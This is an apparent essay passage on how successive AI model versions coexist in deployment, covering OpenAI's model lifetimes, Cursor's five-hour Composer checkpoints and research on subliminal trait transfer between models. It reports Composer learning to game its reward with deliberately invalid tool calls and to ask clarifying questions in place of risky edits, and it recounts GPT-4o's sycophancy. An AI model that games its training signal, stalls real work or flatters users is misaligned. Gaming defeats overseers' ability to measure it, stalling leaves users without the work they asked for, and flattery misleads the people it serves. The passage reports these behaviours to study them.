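OpenAI's API is far from it. Of the 26 main text models in service on November 18, 2026, OpenAI had released 16 in the previous 12 months. Twelve of the 26 had shutdown dates, and the dates OpenAI lists for them give an average life of 602 days, or 1.65 years. The formula then predicts 16 × 1.65 = 26.4 models, very close to the actual 26.

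That agreement is partly luck, because the release count omits models that had already been shut down by November, such as GPT-5.2-Codex, and the average life omits both those models and the ones with no shutdown date. But the calculation does show that OpenAI could reduce the overlap by shortening each model's service life. At the same release rate, a service life of one year would leave 16 models in service, and three months would leave four.

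A count of versions gives a snapshot with ten users the same importance as one with ten million. The effective number of versions corrects for this:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_n^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of requests that go to version $i$. The sum under the line is the chance that two requests picked at random go to the same version. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the diversity of species.

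| Shares of requests | Versions | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 90% and 10% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 50% and 50% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 70%, and 5% for each of six others | 7 | 2.0 |
| One-seventh each | 7 | 7.0 |

The provider with seven checkpoints could therefore have an effective number anywhere from just over one to seven. During a complete rollout from one version to another, the effective number rises from one to two and then returns to one. It averages about 1.6 if the provider moves users at a steady pace.

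OpenAI's list of models gives dates but no usage figures, so nobody outside the company can work out the effective number for its API. For ChatGPT, OpenAI did publish one share in January 2026, when it reported that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. As a rough guide, if GPT-4o also received 0.1% of requests, the effective number for ChatGPT was between 1.002, if all other requests went to one model, and 8.0, if they were spread evenly over the eight other names that ChatGPT offered just before GPT-4o's retirement. GPT-4o itself added almost nothing to either figure.

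A weakness of the measure is that it treats a small group as negligible, although some of the people who kept choosing GPT-4o cared a great deal about which version they had.

### Cursor's five-hour checkpoints

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has released new checkpoints more often than any other provider described here. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. Cursor could ship an improved version "as often as every five hours" to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

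Each cycle goes as follows:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. It turns users' reactions into reward signals.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and makes the changes.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of automated tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it puts the checkpoint into service.

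Cursor also ran A/B tests. With Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply.

These checks leave little time for anyone to notice a subtle fault, and Composer did learn some bad habits. Cursor had at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor noticed this second habit through monitoring and changed the reward.

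Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempt to cheat amounts to a bug report. That may be true of code, which either works or fails. But many users liked the flattering answers GPT-4o gave after its April 2025 update, which is a reason not to rely on the argument more widely.

At the fastest pace, Cursor would produce 4.8 checkpoints a day, or 144 in a 30-day month. How much they overlap depends on how long each stays in service. If each stayed for five hours, $\lambda W$ would be one. If each stayed for a full day, nearly five would be in service together.

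Cursor has a technical reason to keep the overlap short. Training works best when it is on-policy, meaning that the data come from the same checkpoint that is being trained. Reactions to an older checkpoint are less useful, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on them makes it easier to push a behaviour too far. Very frequent releases may therefore lead to something closer to the Wright–Fisher model, with short generations that each replace the last.

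The checkpoints remain discrete. The weights change between releases, not while a checkpoint is answering, and each new set has to pass the tests before release. Cursor named only its larger releases, so a customer who saw only the names would have missed most of the changes. *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?* lists three named releases in about five months: the original Composer in October 2025, Composer 1.5 in February 2026 and then Composer 2.

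Daily Dose of DS, a site that teaches data science, dates Cursor's account to March 2026, and the company may have changed its practice since then. Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, now lists Grok but not Composer under "Models".

### Siblings, or parent and child

A newer version is not necessarily a descendant of the older one. In May 2025, OpenAI described its updates as new post-training. Read literally, this means that the company went back to a base model each time. If it used the same base model, the successive versions of GPT-4o were siblings. The wording does not rule out that OpenAI sometimes continued from the previous version.

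Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are siblings, because Cursor built both on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor's successive five-hour checkpoints are parent and child, because each round of training starts with the weights of the checkpoint in service.

Whether a new version is the child or the sibling of the old one affects how faults persist. A child starts with any faults that training gave its parent and keeps them until later training removes them, while a sibling starts without them but can acquire them through similar training. Both the March and April 2025 versions of GPT-4o were sycophantic. If April's version was the child of March's, it may have inherited the tendency. If they were siblings, OpenAI's training probably produced it twice, and restarting from the base model would not have been enough to prevent it.

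Biologists count siblings born years apart as one generation, so they would call checkpoints trained from the same base model overlapping cohorts rather than overlapping generations. The base model, their common parent, may never be deployed to the public.

Another difficulty is that Cursor's chain of Composer checkpoints may not count as reproduction. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes reproduction from metamorphosis, which replaces an individual but cannot multiply it. A caterpillar, for example, can turn into only one butterfly. If each checkpoint has one successor, the chain looks more like a single organism developing than like a family. It would clearly be reproduction if Cursor trained two different successors from the same checkpoint and kept both.

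### Inheritance through training data

Existing models write some of the example answers that OpenAI uses in post-training. If an older version of GPT-4o wrote some of the answers used to train a newer one, the newer version could have acquired some of the older one's traits without receiving any of its weights.

Training one model on another's answers has parallels in biology, in what Godfrey-Smith calls formal reproduction. A retrovirus such as HIV makes a cell build new virus particles, and normally none of their material comes from the original particle. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same kind misfold in the same way. Godfrey-Smith accepts that retroviruses reproduce but doubts that prions do, because a prion only reshapes a protein that already exists. Training is closer to the prion case, because the older model's answers change some of the behaviour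 of a network that already exists.

Experiments on "subliminal learning" show that this can happen even when the training data seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than it had before fine-tuning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

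The trait does not always pass on intact. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on 100,000 number lists from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The cat-hating teacher's students had picked up the focus on cats but mostly not the dislike. By contrast, students of a teacher that hated the colour crimson rarely named it as their favourite.

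Cloud and colleagues found that a student did not learn the trait when its base model was different from its teacher's. That would make siblings unusually open to influence from one another. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using Pythia, a family of small open models. They trained students under many different settings and counted how many favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students were trained on number lists from a model with no such preference.

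| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The last row is far above chance, so transfer does not strictly require a shared origin, but the effect is much stronger between copies of one model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models. An OLMo student named cats in 1.7% of answers after training on a Qwen teacher's numbers, compared with 1.5% before. The two findings are compatible if transfer between unrelated models is weak and depends on the settings.

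The effect occurs partly because a biased teacher produces some numbers more often than an unbiased one would. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists with the same number frequencies but no other pattern, and these passed on 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models. In OLMo models they passed on only 5% to 36%, so the order or context of the numbers must matter too.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's weights, which is good evidence that LoRA is not essential.

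None of these experiments shows that one version of GPT-4o passed sycophancy to the next. The researchers gave their teachers a strong, artificial preference and trained each student on one teacher's output. OpenAI mixes answers from people and models, then applies reinforcement learning, which could strengthen or remove an inherited trait. But given these experiments, reading through an older model's answers and deleting the ones that show the unwanted behaviour looks inadequate as a precaution.

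### The arguments for each description

The argument for discrete generations starts from the fact that a checkpoint's weights do not change while it is in service. During a rollout, each copy is either old or new. Even when a router switches models within a conversation, each message normally comes from one identifiable checkpoint.

These facts show that the versions are distinct, not that they are separate in time. Human generations overlap even though people do not blend with their grandparents. Frozen weights make a long overlap easier, because a snapshot from 2024 does not age and a provider can keep it in service for as long as customers will pay for it.

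Those who see deployed models as a mixed population can point to how long versions coexist and how their shares shift. Suppose an old model fails at a task 10% of the time and a new one 2%. The service as a whole fails 7.6% of the time when 30% of requests go to the new model, and 3.6% when 80% do. It now fails less than half as often although neither model has improved, and a researcher who measured only the overall failure rate could easily conclude that one had.

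But no user has a model that fails 7.6% of the time. A developer who has pinned the old snapshot sees a 10% failure rate before and after the shift. The average helps estimate how much harm a service does overall, but it can mislead someone choosing a model or looking for the cause of a fault.

Much of the disagreement arises because people count different populations. On April 26, 2025, ChatGPT ran a single generation of GPT-4o, while ChatGPT and the API together ran at least three.
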